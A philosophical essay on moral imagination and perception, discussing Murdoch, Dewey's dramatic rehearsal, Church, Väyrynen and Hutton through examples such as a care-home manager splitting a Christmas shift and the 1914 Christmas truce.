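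Crito already knew how long Socrates had lived in Athens, but he had not considered that those years might amount to a promise. A reader can understand this view and still deny that living in a city commits anyone to dying at its command. Socrates has found a possible way to see his situation, but he needs an argument to show that it is the right one.

### Exploring a particular person

Ratajczyk draws on these ideas in treating moral perception as an exploration of particulars, which he calls "imaginative apprehension". He objects to the usual account, in which Jim comes round the corner and perceives a cat, a fire and wrongness. He argues that Jim's experience is already richer than this, because Jim sees young hoodlums, and seeing somebody as a hoodlum involves many images and associations. Imaginative apprehension can happen at once or take years, and its purpose is to understand better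 whatever the person is facing. So on his view, wrong acts need not look alike, and nobody has to grasp a complicated situation at a glance.

One of Ratajczyk's examples is Deepak Kamur, an Indian mango farmer whose harvest failed in the heatwave of 2022. Kamur told an interviewer that when he looked at his trees, which his grandfather had planted, he saw his family's legacy. Ratajczyk thinks that the family tradition was part of how Kamur saw the orchard, and that Kamur did not first identify a damaged crop and then interpret it as a threat to that tradition.

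That is a believable description of a man looking at his own trees. Another of Ratajczyk's examples is harder to judge. Parents scream at their children in a supermarket, and an onlooker sees them as overworked people with full-time jobs. He does not know what jobs they have. He has imagined a history that makes the screaming easier to forgive, and it may be wrong. He is unlikely to find out, because he would have to talk to them.

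The contrast between exploring particulars and registering properties is also less sharp than it appears. Simplicity, spontaneity and youthfulness are properties, and M ends up ascribing all of them to D. Ratajczyk accepts this, but says that M understands them through a complex of images of D. Audi, who holds that moral features depend on other features, could agree that this is how M discovered what D was like. Ratajczyk argues that on a view like Audi's, M could come to see D as spontaneous only if something physical had changed. That doesn't follow, because such a view is about which of D's features depend on which others, and M may simply have been wrong about those features for years.

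A case in which imagination seems to be missing makes a better argument for its importance. The novelist Uwe Timm read the diary his older brother kept at the front as a soldier in the SS Totenkopf Division. The brother noted movements, air attacks and the numbers of dead and wounded. He wrote no insults about the Russians, but no word of sympathy for anybody either. This "partial blindness", as Timm called it, terrified him. Ratajczyk concedes that the brother may have written this way to protect himself, so the diary can't show what he failed to see. But it does show that a record can contain no hateful images and still leave out nearly everything that matters.

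### Kind self-deception and cruel imagination

M may be deceiving herself when she comes to see D more kindly, because she has several reasons to want a better opinion of her. It is unpleasant to despise one's son's wife, and M has just accused herself of jealousy and snobbery. If D has died, M may also feel that she ought to think well of her. A person who feels guilty about a harsh judgement can easily overcorrect, and D may really have been rude. Murdoch stipulates that M's new view of D is truthful, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Murdoch recognised it need not have been.

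Murdoch's standard rules out flattery. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* describes her idea of goodness as seeing people without distortion from one's fears, expectations or wishes. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that one can attend lovingly to people while fully recognising their faults. For example, M might have concluded that D was indeed rude, but mostly when D was nervous, and that M had often made her nervous.

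Murdoch gives only a case in which the second view of a person is more favorable, so it is easy to assume that the more favorable view is the truer one. An example of the opposite would have helped. A woman might enjoy the company of a charming son-in-law who bullies her daughter, and explain away her daughter's silences at dinner. If she looks again, justly and lovingly, she should come to think worse of him.

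Cruel pictures of people can be imaginative too. In April 2015, after a boat carrying refugees sank off the Libyan coast and over 400 people died, Katie Hopkins wrote in *The Sun* that migrants were like cockroaches and suggested drilling holes in boats. Silvia Panizza argues in *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* that Hopkins and her critics already differed in what they perceived, before they applied any principles. Hopkins presented the refugees as beings who call for no concern at all, rather than acknowledging that their situation was dreadful and arguing that Britain unfortunately owed its resources to its own citizens.

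Panizza explains this partly by what Hopkins noticed and what she left out. Hopkins concentrated on people arriving uninvited and wanting a share of someone else's comfort, and left out what they were fleeing and how frightened they were. Panizza holds that such omissions make a picture false as well as incomplete. But the comparison with cockroaches also adds colour and goes beyond the strictly factual, so it fits Murdoch's description of imagining. Murdoch would have to call it fantasy, so she needs a way to tell fantasy from imagination.

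### Can M tell imagination from fantasy?

Murdoch says the pictures fantasy produces are false, but M can't use falsity as a test unless she already knows the truth about D, which is what she is trying to find out. Murdoch also calls these pictures banal, which fits the old habit of comparing hated people to vermin, but M's description of D as "delightfully youthful" is hardly original either.

Looking for egoism is more useful because M can do it without learning anything more about D. Once she sees that she is jealous, she has a reason to distrust her first picture of D and look again, whether or not that picture is correct. For the same reason, a court would keep a defendant's business rival off the jury without first deciding whether the defendant was guilty. Jealous people are sometimes right, though, so M may look again and find that her first picture was correct.

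Some distortions have little to do with the ego. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Murdoch for neglecting social stereotypes, which people absorb without choosing to and often without noticing. M might get over her jealousy completely and still hear D's accent as vulgar because all her friends do. Clarke points out that Murdoch's account allows M to question this too, and M does suspect herself of snobbery. But she would need to examine what her friends take for granted, which introspection alone may not reveal.

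M can also ask whether anything could change her new picture. Stern notes that Murdoch describes people as constantly testing the images they make. M could try to think of behavior by D that she would now count as rude. If she can't think of any, she has probably exchanged one fixed picture for another. But even this test can fail. A jealous husband keeps revising his picture of his wife, fitting every late train into it. His revisions resemble the circle of interpretation that Gallego-Ortiz describes, except that they take him further from the truth. Gallego-Ortiz says that the idea of the Good guides imagination in the right direction but has no determinate content, so the husband could sincerely believe that he was following it.

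So M can find signs of fantasy without knowing the truth about D, but whether her new picture of D is imagination in Murdoch's sense depends on that truth. The distinction is still useful. Seeing and hallucinating also differ in whether the thing is really there, and people can usually tell them apart by moving closer or asking someone else. In the case of the refugees, checking is easy, since survivors can describe their fear and explain why they got into the boat. Checking is harder with D, because it is unclear whether there is a single fact about her being juvenile or refreshingly simple, and both descriptions might be fair at different times.

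Removing D from the story let Murdoch show that the change was in M, but it also made M's new picture of D even harder to check, because D was the person best placed to correct it. M can still compare the picture with her memories and with what her son says. If D has emigrated rather than died, M could also write to her.

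## Whether imagined alternatives are part of what is seen

Murdoch bases her case for the importance of imagination on how people see one another. Other philosophers base theirs on how people see ordinary objects, such as a suitcase on a station platform. Only the front of the suitcase reflects light into a traveller's eyes, but it looks to her like a solid thing with a back. Philosophers call this amodal perception, the experience of parts of an object that are not stimulating any of the senses. Bence Nanay argued in 2010 that mental imagery supplies the hidden back. If he is right, the traveller uses her imagination just by looking at the suitcase, and perhaps Tim could use his in the same way while he watches a cab go by.

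P. F. Strawson had made a related suggestion in "Imagination and Perception" (1970). Someone who sees a silent, motionless dog as a dog sees it as a creature that could bark or run, though she may not picture it doing either. Strawson thought that past and possible perceptions of dogs are in some sense alive in the present one, and he followed Kant in attributing this to the imagination.

*Doubts about Moral Perception* (Väyrynen, 2017) reproduces a drawing which suggests that the traveller does more than believe the suitcase has a back. The drawing shows several ordinary horses and a black box, with a horse's hindquarters sticking out on one side of the box and a horse's head and forelegs on the other. Judging by the other horses, the box must hide parts of two animals. People still see one very long horse, even when they know better. If they were only forming a belief about the hidden part,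 the belief should change with the evidence.

That still doesn't show that the hidden part comes from imagery. Gow (2019) describes two other accounts. The psychologist James Gibson thought people perceive the hidden surface itself, without any sensation of it. The philosopher Alva Noë thinks people experience it as present although it is out of view, roughly because they know how to bring it into view. Gow also gives reasons to doubt that such experiences are perceptual at all. One is that perception can cause an experience that isn't itself perceptual. For example, the smell of toast may make someone imagine coffee, but she doesn't smell the coffee. *Do we visually experience objects occluded parts* goes further and argues against the idea that people have a visual sense of the unseen parts of things. Robert Briscoe, replying to Nanay, concluded that amodal perception has no single explanation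 and involves imagery in some cases and vision proper or belief in others.

So the argument from suitcases starts from a disputed claim about suitcases, but it is still worth asking what would follow for moral perception if that claim were true.

### Church on imagination and objectivity

Jennifer Church's *Possibilities of Perception* (2013) gives the most general theory of this kind. Church holds that imagining other viewpoints and possibilities helps to create and validate experiences of "self-evident objectivity", by which she means experiences that themselves make it evident that something is objectively so.

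In *Imagination and the Experience of Moral Objectivity*, Church (2022) considers a notion of objectivity on which an objective property can exist even when we fail to notice it. It isn't obvious how a glimpse could present something as objective in this sense, since it shows only how the thing looks from one place at one moment. Imagined viewpoints could supply what is missing. Suppose someone is watching a blackbird in a hedge. If she also imagines, without stopping to think about it, how the bird would look from the other side, she experiences it as something that other people could look at too and that would still be there if she turned away.

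Imagined possibilities could play a similar role in seeing causes. When the bird lands on a twig, the twig dips. To see the bird make it dip, rather than just see one event follow the other, she needs some sense that the twig would otherwise have stayed still.

Church begins with birds and trees and extends her theory to causes, reasons, other people's mental states and people's obligations to one another. On her account of obligations, as Hutton summarises it in *Moral Experience*, a person perceives moral properties by imagining different ways of going on from the present situation, and the moral principles the person already believes limit which of these ways are "morally possible". If all the morally possible ways involve a certain kind of action, the person perceives that kind of action as obligatory. Similarly, a walker looking down on a valley might see that she will have to cross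 the river, because every path to the village crosses it.

At the kerb, Tim might imagine the scene from the driver's seat, where the woman comes into view before he does. This would make her part of what happened, rather than incidental to his good luck. If he imagines the cab stopping for a white woman in her place, he may experience her colour as the cause of the cab passing her. He can then imagine riding away without a word, offering her the cab, suggesting they share it or telling the driver that she was there first.

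Suppose Tim believes that nobody should profit from an insult to someone else without trying to put it right. Riding away in silence is then not morally possible, and every remaining option involves doing something for the woman. On Church's theory, he perceives that he owes her something, though not that he owes her this particular cab. If he instead believes only that a cab belongs to whoever it stops for, riding away is still morally possible, and he perceives no obligation.

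The theory explains well how a situation could come to seem objectively unjust to Tim. It is less clear that imagination also validates the experience, because Tim supplies all the viewpoints himself. Wittgenstein compared checking something in one's imagination to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports are true.

### From suitcases to wrongs

Ratajczyk sees little reason to doubt that imagination contributes to seeing moral situations as it does to seeing suitcases. He uses this comparison to answer the objection that onlookers first see what is going on and only then interpret it imaginatively. If imagery is part of seeing a suitcase, imagination can be involved during seeing, not just afterward. In 2015, Robert Cowan used a similar argument to defend the narrower claim that people perceive moral properties such as wrongness.

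The comparison helps answer the objection that wrongness has no look. The back of the suitcase adds no colour or outline to what the traveller sees, yet it affects how the suitcase looks. Perhaps wrongness affects how things look in the same way.

Väyrynen replies that this assumes what Cowan needs to prove. Someone alone in a dark forest hears strange noises and feels frightened. Her fear belongs to her overall experience, which would be different without it, but it isn't one of the things she hears. Väyrynen accepts that a sense of wrongness belongs to an onlooker's overall experience in this way. To support Cowan, the onlooker's background beliefs would have to add wrongness to the perceptual part of the experience, and the suitcase example can't show that they do.

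### What corresponds to walking round it

A traveller who wonders about the back of the suitcase can walk round it. She may find a second handle or a large hole, whether or not she had imagined one. Tim could have checked some of what he imagined in the same way, by walking up the pavement to see whether a parked van blocked the driver's view, or by asking the driver why he hadn't stopped. But even if the answers were all as bad as he feared, he could not then move somewhere else and see the injustice itself, as the traveller can see the back of the suitcase.

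Väyrynen argues against moral perception by pointing to a difference in how people check their impressions. Someone who suspects that a barn is only a facade looks more closely, and someone who doubts that two lines differ in length measures them. But when an act strikes a person as wrong and she wonders whether it really is, she usually imagines the situation from a different perspective or searches for a relevant feature she has overlooked. Väyrynen thinks this is how one would expect her to check a step in her thinking.

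Imagining can turn up something unexpected, though. A person who pictures carrying her sofa up a narrow staircase may realise that it will jam at the turn. Tim may likewise realise, when he pictures the road from the driver's seat, that the cab must have passed within a few feet of the woman. But imagining can show him only what follows from what he already knows or believes. Walking round a suitcase and talking to the woman don't have this limit. She may tell him that three other cabs have gone past her this evening, or that she waved this one on because she was waiting for her husband.

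### Seeing or a habit of thought

In Väyrynen's explanation, the burning of the cat in Harman's example strikes Jim as wrong because Jim has long believed that it is normally wrong to make animals suffer for no reason. When he sees the fire, he moves from recognizing what the boys are doing to thinking it wrong, so habitually that he doesn't notice the step. He feels horror as he does so, and the seeing, the horror and the thought feel like a single experience.

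Väyrynen defends this explanation while allowing that beliefs can influence what people see, and that people may literally see that something is a pine tree, not just see its shape and colour. But he denies that wrongness works the same way. He compares moral cases to that of Marie, a trained physicist who sees a trail of vapour bubbles in a cloud chamber and says she can just see that a proton is going by. Her response is immediate, reliable and confident, whereas an untrained person would have to reason from the trail to the proton. This doesn't show that protons appear in Marie's visual experience, since a trained habit of judgement would explain her response equally well.

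Väyrynen also describes a winemaker, Greg, who classifies a wine as fine based on the various qualities he tastes in it, and a connoisseur, Michael, who says he can taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no reason to credit Michael with an ability Greg lacks. Michael's judgement may just come faster and feel more closely connected to the taste.

Väyrynen's best argument is that people have the same moral response to situations they aren't seeing firsthand. Something can strike a person as bad when they look at a photograph of a street child, imagine a hit-and-run, or are told that somebody screamed abuse at a speaker. A single habit of thought that can start from a sight, a picture, a description or an imagined scene would explain all these responses. Anyone who explains Jim's response as a special kind of seeing needs another ability to explain the rest.

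This fits Tim particularly well, because he rethinks the incident from memory after the cab has gone. The driver's conduct would also be unjust partly because of a long history of similar refusals, which nobody could see by watching the incident. Väyrynen notes that the facts that make something wrong often include social and historical ones that don't appear in perceptual experience.

People go on seeing the long horse after they know better, which suggests a way to test the two explanations. If wrongness is also part of what people see, acts should still look wrong to them after they stop believing the acts are wrong. Some acts do. Väyrynen discusses a person who still feels disgust at gay couples showing affection, long after concluding that there is nothing wrong with it. But disgust can persist without any perception of wrongness, so both explanations can account for this case. People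 who come to think that eating meat is wrong, however, often start to experience it differently, which suggests that their moral impressions follow their beliefs. Väyrynen admits that this evidence is anecdotal.

Church could accept that Tim's response is a habit but deny that this makes it less perceptual. Imagining the far side of a blackbird is presumably a habit too, and the birdwatcher still sees the bird. Roelofs, in *Amodal Mind-Perception*, proposes a compromise of this sort about other minds, arguing that amodal perception shows how to combine the views that we perceive them and that we infer them. Tim might then both infer and perceive the girl's disappointment. He could still be wrong about it, so for moral knowledge, whether the process is reliable matters more than what we call it.

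### Where the habit comes from

Faraci's main concern in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge* is reliability. He imagines a fake cat-burning, with an animatronic cat and holographic fire. Onlookers who were fooled would experience it as wrong even though no animal was suffering. Faraci concludes that their sense of wrongness depends on the non-moral features they seem to see. In earlier work, he had argued that such an experience gives someone knowledge only if she knows that those features make an act wrong.

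She might have learned this by perception too. People learn that a certain smell means rain by noticing that the two go together. But to learn in this way that burning cats is wrong, she would first have to perceive the wrongness on several occasions, and for that she would need some further principle, such as that causing suffering is wrong. The same question then arises about how she learned that principle. Faraci concluded that this chain of principles has to end in moral knowledge that doesn't come from perception.

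Preston Werner objected that people often make such transitions without knowing any principle. He can tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear, for example, but can't say which differences in tone he relies on. Faraci accepts this and asks what makes the unconscious process reliable. He compares Sam, who believes that burning cats is wrong, with Diane, whose perceptual system makes the same connection though she has no belief about it. Suppose both simply absorbed the connection from their culture. If this means that Sam doesn't know that the burning in front of him is wrong, then Diane doesn't know it either.

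Werner suggests that people learn to see chairs through feedback that reinforces some of their perceptions and undermines others. A child who mistakes a cardboard box for a chair falls when he sits on it. In the segregated town, a child who sees nothing wrong when the shopkeeper ignores a Black customer may never be corrected, and everyone around him may confirm his mistake. Faraci allows that the problem is easier for philosophers who think "wrong" can be defined in non-moral terms, since applying the word consistently might then be enough. Everyone else has to explain how people's moral responses became reliable, and appealing to perception doesn't do this.

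Church's theory has the same problem. Tim learned from his upbringing which ways of going on are morally possible, so what he perceives by imagining them is only as reliable as that upbringing.

### Wilma and the novel

Hutton objects that Church's theory can't explain how an experience could change someone's moral outlook. His main example is Fred, whom the philosopher Richard Werner invented in 1983. Fred is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by the overall good and harm they produce. After careful thought, he has decided that slavery would be justified in the few cases where it prevented enough evil or achieved enough good. Then he watches *Roots*, a television series about slavery in America, and gives up utilitarianism because it conflicts with the obvious wrongness of slavery.

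Hutton adds Wilma, who starts with the same beliefs as Fred and changes her mind in the same way, but by reading the novel of *Roots*. She sees only words on a page, so if she perceives the wrongness of slavery at all, she must do so in imagination. Hutton thinks Church's theory offers the most promising account of how. But Wilma's utilitarian principles determine which ways of going on count as morally possible for her. She can imagine a society that gives slaves drugs to stop their physical and emotional pain, and uses their labour to do a great deal of good. Her principles permit this, so abolishing slavery isn't part of every morally possible way of going on. Her imagination therefore can't present slavery as wrong in itself, even though the novel convinces her that it is.

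It doesn't help to say that Wilma draws on past perceptions of wrongness instead of principles. *Roots* could then affect her only if she had already witnessed similar deeds and perceived them as wrong. But Hutton thinks fiction is powerful partly because it can change people's outlook with scenes unlike any they have perceived. He believes emotion explains Wilma's change better. He imagines another viewer of the series, Barney, who understands everything the characters go through but cannot feel anything for them. Hutton expects that Barney would keep his old principles.

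Ratajczyk answers that Hutton considers too few kinds of imagining. People can imagine what they might do without letting principles guide them, and what they imagine can matter morally without presenting anything as right or wrong. That seems true, but it doesn't explain why the novel makes Wilma think that slavery is wrong and not just very sad.

Church might do better to say that people don't always know what they find acceptable. When Wilma pictures the drugged slaves in detail, she may be unable to go on regarding the arrangement as permissible, whatever her theory implies. Something other than her stated principles would then be limiting her imagination. If it were an emotion, Church would have to concede Hutton's point, but it could also be a belief about slavery that she had never acknowledged. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon explains Fred's conversion by this kind of belief. Hutton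 finds that uncharitable, since it implies that people who give up an ethical theory had contradictory beliefs all along. But most people probably do have some contradictory moral beliefs, so the explanation is not very uncharitable.

### What an imaginative second look can justify

Tim's change of mind is smaller than Wilma's. He presumably believed all along that drivers shouldn't refuse people because of their colour, but had not noticed that a driver might have done so. Hutton does not object to imagination in cases like this. He thinks *Roots* probably helped many white viewers put themselves in the position of enslaved people and recognise psychological effects of slavery that they had overlooked. They could then draw new conclusions from principles they already held. So looking at a case again can justify a new belief about it even when the principles stay the same, as long as the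 principles and the facts are right.

When the principles are wrong, Väyrynen's rule is "garbage in, garbage out". Another man at the kerb might believe, without any justification, that Black passengers are dangerous. He pictures the cab stopping for the woman and a robbery following, and concludes that the driver was sensible to go past. However vivid these alternatives are, they add no support to his belief, because they came from it. Väyrynen thinks that moral perception, if it exists, would resemble memory, which some philosophers think can pass on the justification a belief already has but can't provide any of its own.

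Wilma needs a justification that her old principles can't supply. Sophie Grace Chappell thinks experience can provide one (*Phenomenal Socialism*, 2024). On her view, people encounter values directly, as they encounter tables and trees. A single encounter can count as evidence whatever theory they hold, and can even overturn their whole outlook. Chappell presents this as a description of experience, not an argument. It describes Wilma well, but it would also describe someone whose outlook had changed after watching a skilful propaganda film.

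In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, Hutton suggests that emotions may change perceptual experience so that things look wrong. Such experiences could, he suggests, justify moral beliefs without relying on further moral beliefs, but only if the emotions behind them are in good order. Wilma's horror meets this condition if it is the right response to slavery. The filmgoer's hatred does not meet it if the people he has learned to hate did nothing to deserve it, which he can find out by checking the film's claims. Wilma can also check her novel against the history of slavery. But Fred had already taken the suffering into account when he defended slavery, so a utilitarian could agree with her about all the facts and still think her horror had misled her.

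## The pragmatist view: imagination tries out actions and finds new ones

Wilma has nothing to decide while she reads her novel, and neither does Murdoch's M, whose daughter-in-law has emigrated or died. The American philosopher John Dewey was more interested in people who have to act and can't just do what they usually do. He was a founder of pragmatism, a school of philosophy that starts from practice. He thought people use imagination to find out what their possible actions would really be like.

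Suppose Ruth runs a small care home. One of her two carers, Priya or Owen, has to work from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on Christmas Day. Ruth normally gives a day off to whoever asks first, but this year she received both requests on the same morning.

### Dewey's dramatic rehearsal

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey (1922) describes deliberation as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action." Deliberation starts when something blocks a habit, as the two requests block Ruth's. Dewey uses "habit" for any acquired pattern of activity, including both smoking and a manager's way of filling a rota.

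Ruth can't act on her habit, but she continues to act in imagination, trying each thing she is inclined to do and picturing what would follow. The results she imagines attract or repel her, which strengthens some inclinations, weakens others and may awaken new ones. If she doesn't like a result, she can take back the imagined action more easily than she could a real one once the rota was on the wall.

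So Ruth pictures telling Owen that he has to work Christmas. She hears herself explain that Priya has children and winces, because Priya will still have children next year. By that reasoning, Owen would work every Christmas until he had children of his own. Ruth had not thought of this while only comparing two request forms.

Dewey rejected the utilitarian idea that people deliberate by adding up future pleasures and pains. In the doctoral thesis *Moral Creativity*, Ratajczyk (2023) explains that Dewey thought we can't know how we will feel later, but can feel how we respond now to what we imagine. Ruth's wince therefore counts as a present reaction to the plan, whether or not she would feel bad on the day.

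The rehearsal ends when some course of action looks open. Dewey compares this to a sailor planning a voyage, who keeps deliberating while he pictures rocks and gales and sets out when he pictures open sea. He thinks deliberation begins with competing preferences rather than indifference. Ruth has to deliberate because she wants both to be kind to Priya's children and to be fair to Owen.

### A third option for Ruth

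After Ruth has rehearsed both options, she has noticed the following:

- If Priya has the day off, her children have their mother at home. Owen works his second Christmas running and can expect a third. His mother, who is a widow, eats alone.
- If Owen has the day off, he gets his turn and his mother has company. Priya's children spend Christmas without her, though they are too young to understand why.

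Ruth dislikes both, and then she thinks of splitting the shift in half. Now she remembers hearing in the staff room weeks before that Priya's children open their presents after breakfast and that Owen's mother serves dinner at seven. These facts made no difference while she was deciding who should work the whole shift, because it ran through both occasions. If Owen works until two and Priya takes over, neither has to miss the part of the day they care about most.

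When Ruth rehearses this plan too, she finds a problem. At two the residents will be in the middle of Christmas lunch, and several of them need help eating. They had not been a factor in her choice between the first two options, because one carer would have been there all day under either. She moves the handover to three.

She also understands her problem differently. She began by asking who had the better claim to the day, and now she asks which hours each of them needs. Dewey thought that good deliberation often works like this, combining competing inclinations in a new action that partly satisfies each. He called deliberation rational to the degree that it "flexibly remakes old aims and habits."

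### Whether relevance is fixed beforehand

*What Maisie Knew*, an article on the Henry James novel of that name, argues that a more familiar view of moral judgment neglects imagination. On that view, people first survey the morally relevant facts and then judge what anyone in that situation ought to do. Ruth's case suggests another difficulty, since she could not have completed the survey before she began trying things out. Dewey would say that a proposed action has no clear meaning until someone follows it into the situations it leads to. In his words, "we know a road only by what we see as we travel on it." Fesmire (2003), in *John Dewey and Moral Imagination*, adds that nobody can tell in advance which acts are morally significant, since even the most innocuous one could have consequences that matter.

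This is a good argument that people can't identify every relevant fact in advance, but it doesn't follow that facts become relevant only when somebody thinks of them. A key under the doormat is useful to a woman locked out of her house even if she doesn't know it is there. Likewise, the hour of Owen's dinner counted in favour of splitting the shift before Ruth thought of doing so.

But the dinner hour had no bearing on the choice between her first two options, so a list of the facts relevant to that choice would have rightly left it out. If the law had required a single carer for the whole twelve hours, the dinner hour would never have mattered. Relevance therefore depends partly on what a person can do, though not on what she has thought of. This is a weaker claim than Dewey may have wanted, but it explains why people who consider only the options they have already thought of can overlook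 relevant facts that they know.

Ruth should also be careful about applying what she learns here to other cases. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, connects Dewey with moral particularism, the view that there are few or no true moral principles. For a particularist, a feature that matters in one case, real or imaginary, need not matter in the next. If Owen spends next Christmas abroad, for example, his mother's dinner hour won't matter. Jackson argues that Dewey's analysis of imagination can still explain how people learn from imaginary cases, and does so better than the particularist Jonathan Dancy.

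### Metaphors and typical cases

Ruth's first question, about who had the better claim, may have come from a metaphor. Johnson's *Moral Imagination* (1993) challenges the view that people make ethical decisions by applying universal laws to concrete situations, and argues that imagination is essential to the process. One metaphor he analysed treats morality as bookkeeping. In Fesmire's detailed account, a good deed earns credit, while anyone who benefits from one or does wrong goes into debt, which is why people say that a criminal owes a debt to society. Ruth uses this metaphor when she tells herself that she owes Owen a Christmas.

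The metaphor leads her to consider that Owen worked last year, which does matter. But the books record only what each carer has given and received, so they give her no reason to think about the residents' lunch. Fesmire complains that bookkeeping suppresses empathy and covers only the isolated actions of separate individuals.

Johnson also claims that moral concepts have prototypes. On the classical theory, everything that meets a concept's definition is an equally good example of it. On the prototype theory, people classify things by how closely they resemble typical examples, so a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Cheating a customer with a false promise is a typical lie, while telling a friend you are busy on the night of his surprise party is a marginal one. Prototypes could affect what people notice. Someone whose idea of a thief is a burglar with a torch may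 not notice theft when an employer trims ten minutes from everyone's timesheet.

Park (2013) examines Johnson's argument in *Prototypes, exemplars, and theoretical & applied ethics* and concludes that moral concepts may have this structure. A 1994 reviewer of Johnson's book in the *Review of Metaphysics* was more sceptical, arguing that cognitive science could teach ethics "very little" and pointing out that Johnson mostly cited moral philosophers. Johnson acknowledges in an essay that knowing why so many people were attracted to Nazi values doesn't tell us whether those values were good. For the same reason, discovering that people think about morality as bookkeeping can't show whether they should. But it can still help Ruth, because once she realises that she thinks this way, she can ask what she is leaving out.

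Fesmire would rather compare moral conduct to art. He describes good artists as perceptive, creative, expressive, skilled and able to anticipate how an audience will respond. Jazz players, for example, have to listen to one another while they improvise. Skill also keeps the number of options manageable, so that they come "in neither droughts nor floods". Ruth, for instance, doesn't waste time considering closing the home for Christmas. Fesmire admits that jazz may be a poor model for dealing with people who mean harm, and that a metaphor can highlight things but can't justify them. His comparison makes it easy to understand why noticing and inventing so often go together, but Ruth can't use it to judge whether her invention is fair.

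### The recall coordinator at Ford

Patricia Werhane, who writes on business ethics, uses the concept of moral imagination to explain how intelligent, reasonable managers come to do harm. *Moral Imagination and the Search for Ethical Decision-Making in Management* discusses Dennis Gioia, a former recall coordinator at Ford. Ford's Pinto had a fuel tank that could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. In 1992 Gioia published an article acknowledging that he had not recognised ethical issues while doing the job.

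Werhane argues that people miss or misinterpret important information because of their mental models, the routine ways they look at things. For instance, a recall coordinator might read every accident report only to check whether the same part has failed often enough to justify a recall. He could then read about people burning in their cars and notice only that there were still too few failures.

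In *A Note on Moral Imagination* (1997), Werhane says that ignorance, insensitivity and weakness of character do not fully explain such mistakes. In a later book, she recommends that managers become aware of their mental models, learn to evaluate them and look for workable alternatives, which takes more than sensitivity to ethical issues. *Moral Imagination in the 21st Century* (Werhane and Bevan, 2025) lists industry norms and performance indicators among the familiar schemas managers fall back on.

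Gioia's confession is good evidence that a person can handle the relevant information as part of their job and miss its moral importance. But it is one man's recollection, years later, of what he was thinking. People also find it easier to admit that they missed a problem than that they saw it and did nothing, so some of what they remember as a failure to notice may have been reluctance to act.

### Jeff and his sister's boyfriend

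Gioia needed to look at his files differently, but the comedian Jeff Simmermon knew what was wrong and couldn't think what to do about it. He was a student teacher at his younger sister's school when he saw her boyfriend shove her violently against a locker. Punishment had never had much effect on the boy, and Jeff doubted his sister would listen to him. At the end of the day, still with no plan, he met the boyfriend in an empty hallway and kissed him. According to Jeff, the boy had nothing more to do with his sister.

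In *Moral Imagination, Perception, and Judgment*, Biss (2014) identifies four main conceptions of moral imagination. According to Ratajczyk, Biss argues that existing theories treat it either as a way of seeing (her main examples are Murdoch and Nussbaum) or as an aspect of moral judgement (her main example is Dewey). Her fourth conception is the capacity to generate new possibilities for morally good action, which she argues the standard categories of perception and judgement do not account for well.

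Jeff's story, which Biss uses, illustrates the argument. Looking more closely at the shove would not have led Jeff to think of a kiss, and neither would making better judgements or more of them. He had already judged correctly that his sister needed protecting and that more discipline would not help.

Biss may be underestimating Dewey, since rehearsal as Dewey describes it can also produce new actions, as it did when Ruth split the shift. But Jeff didn't rehearse anything before the kiss, which surprised him as much as it surprised the boy.

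It is also doubtful whether the kiss was morally good. The student teacher kissed a pupil without his consent, and may have got the result by humiliating him. Ratajczyk discusses what some writers call dark creativity, such as the ingenuity of terrorists planning an attack. Someone therefore has to judge a new possibility after it has appeared, and this may take more care than usual because nobody has experience of the action.

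New actions can also confuse the people who witness them. In *Moral Imagination and the Problem of Reception*, Biss (2017) discusses a woman who avoids expressing gratitude she does not owe and seems rude to others. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun holds that such a woman does the right thing but fails to express a virtue, because expressing something requires others to understand it. Biss, however, thinks the woman can express a virtue even if everyone misreads her, as long as her idea of self-respect keeps some connection with the terms other people use. She adds that it is up to the woman to decide how to respond to the misunderstanding. The onlookers may need the kind of imagination Murdoch described to recognize her apparent rudeness as self-respect.

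### Thinking of it and doing it

Ratajczyk distinguishes imagination from creativity differently than Biss does. The imaginative apprehension he finds in Murdoch can take place entirely in someone's mind, but he thinks moral creativity requires people to do something that improves a situation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who points out that Rimbaud stopped being a creative poet when he gave up writing poetry, even if verses may have occurred to him on his travels. By this standard, if Ruth thinks of the split shift but never suggests it, she has been imaginative but not creative.

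One of Ratajczyk's examples shows why action matters. On Christmas Eve 1914, German soldiers on the Western Front put lighted trees along the top of their trench. Fritz Jung, a lieutenant, recalled that English soldiers began shouting in German that they were friends. His captain suspected a trick and ordered the men to fire. No shots came back, and the shouting grew louder. Then a soldier named Echte climbed out to look and found a group of unarmed Englishmen. More men followed, and the two sides shook hands and exchanged gifts.

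Nobody in the German trench could have learned by imagination alone that the English were unarmed. The captain had also imagined the situation, and he had pictured an ambush. Each step showed the soldiers something they could base the next one on, so they reached a truce that none of Jung's men had planned. Ratajczyk therefore describes moral creativity as imagination in action, and he thinks it can include both Murdoch's exploring and Dewey's experimenting.

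### Rehearsing an excuse

If Ruth likes Priya better, she may picture Priya's children in tears and Owen shrugging off another shift. She could then give Priya the day off and believe she had thought hard about it.

Dewey was aware of this danger. He says a choice is unreasonable when one object grows in the imagination until it leaves no room for alternatives. He takes from William James the idea that a passion keeps the imagination dwelling on whatever feeds it. His example is Oliver Cromwell, who indulged in fits of anger when he wanted to do things his conscience would not justify. Dewey's remedy is to have more passions. Sympathy can check hatred, while curiosity, caution and respect for other people's freedom keep sympathy from turning into meddling. A reasonable choice gives proper weight to all these tendencies, and the person can sense whether it does.

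That describes a fair-minded person well, but it is less helpful to someone who isn't one. A man who finds a wallet and cares only about money has no competing tendencies to reconcile, so he reaches harmony at once and keeps the wallet. To explain why this is wrong, Dewey has to appeal to the owner's loss, which matters whether or not it troubles the finder.

Other people can supply the resistance that a biased imagination leaves out. Fesmire describes a family deciding whether to buy a house, who imagine living there but also visit it, consult specialists and talk to one another. Ruth could ask Owen. He might tell her that his mother is going to his sister's this year, and that he would gladly work all twelve hours for the holiday pay. Ruth would then have to drop her plan, even though it was considerate.

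People who decide by principle can find excuses too, since Ruth could just as easily have adopted a rule that parents come first. The objection would apply to most other ways of deciding, so it is a reason to check what one has imagined.

### Inventing and seeing

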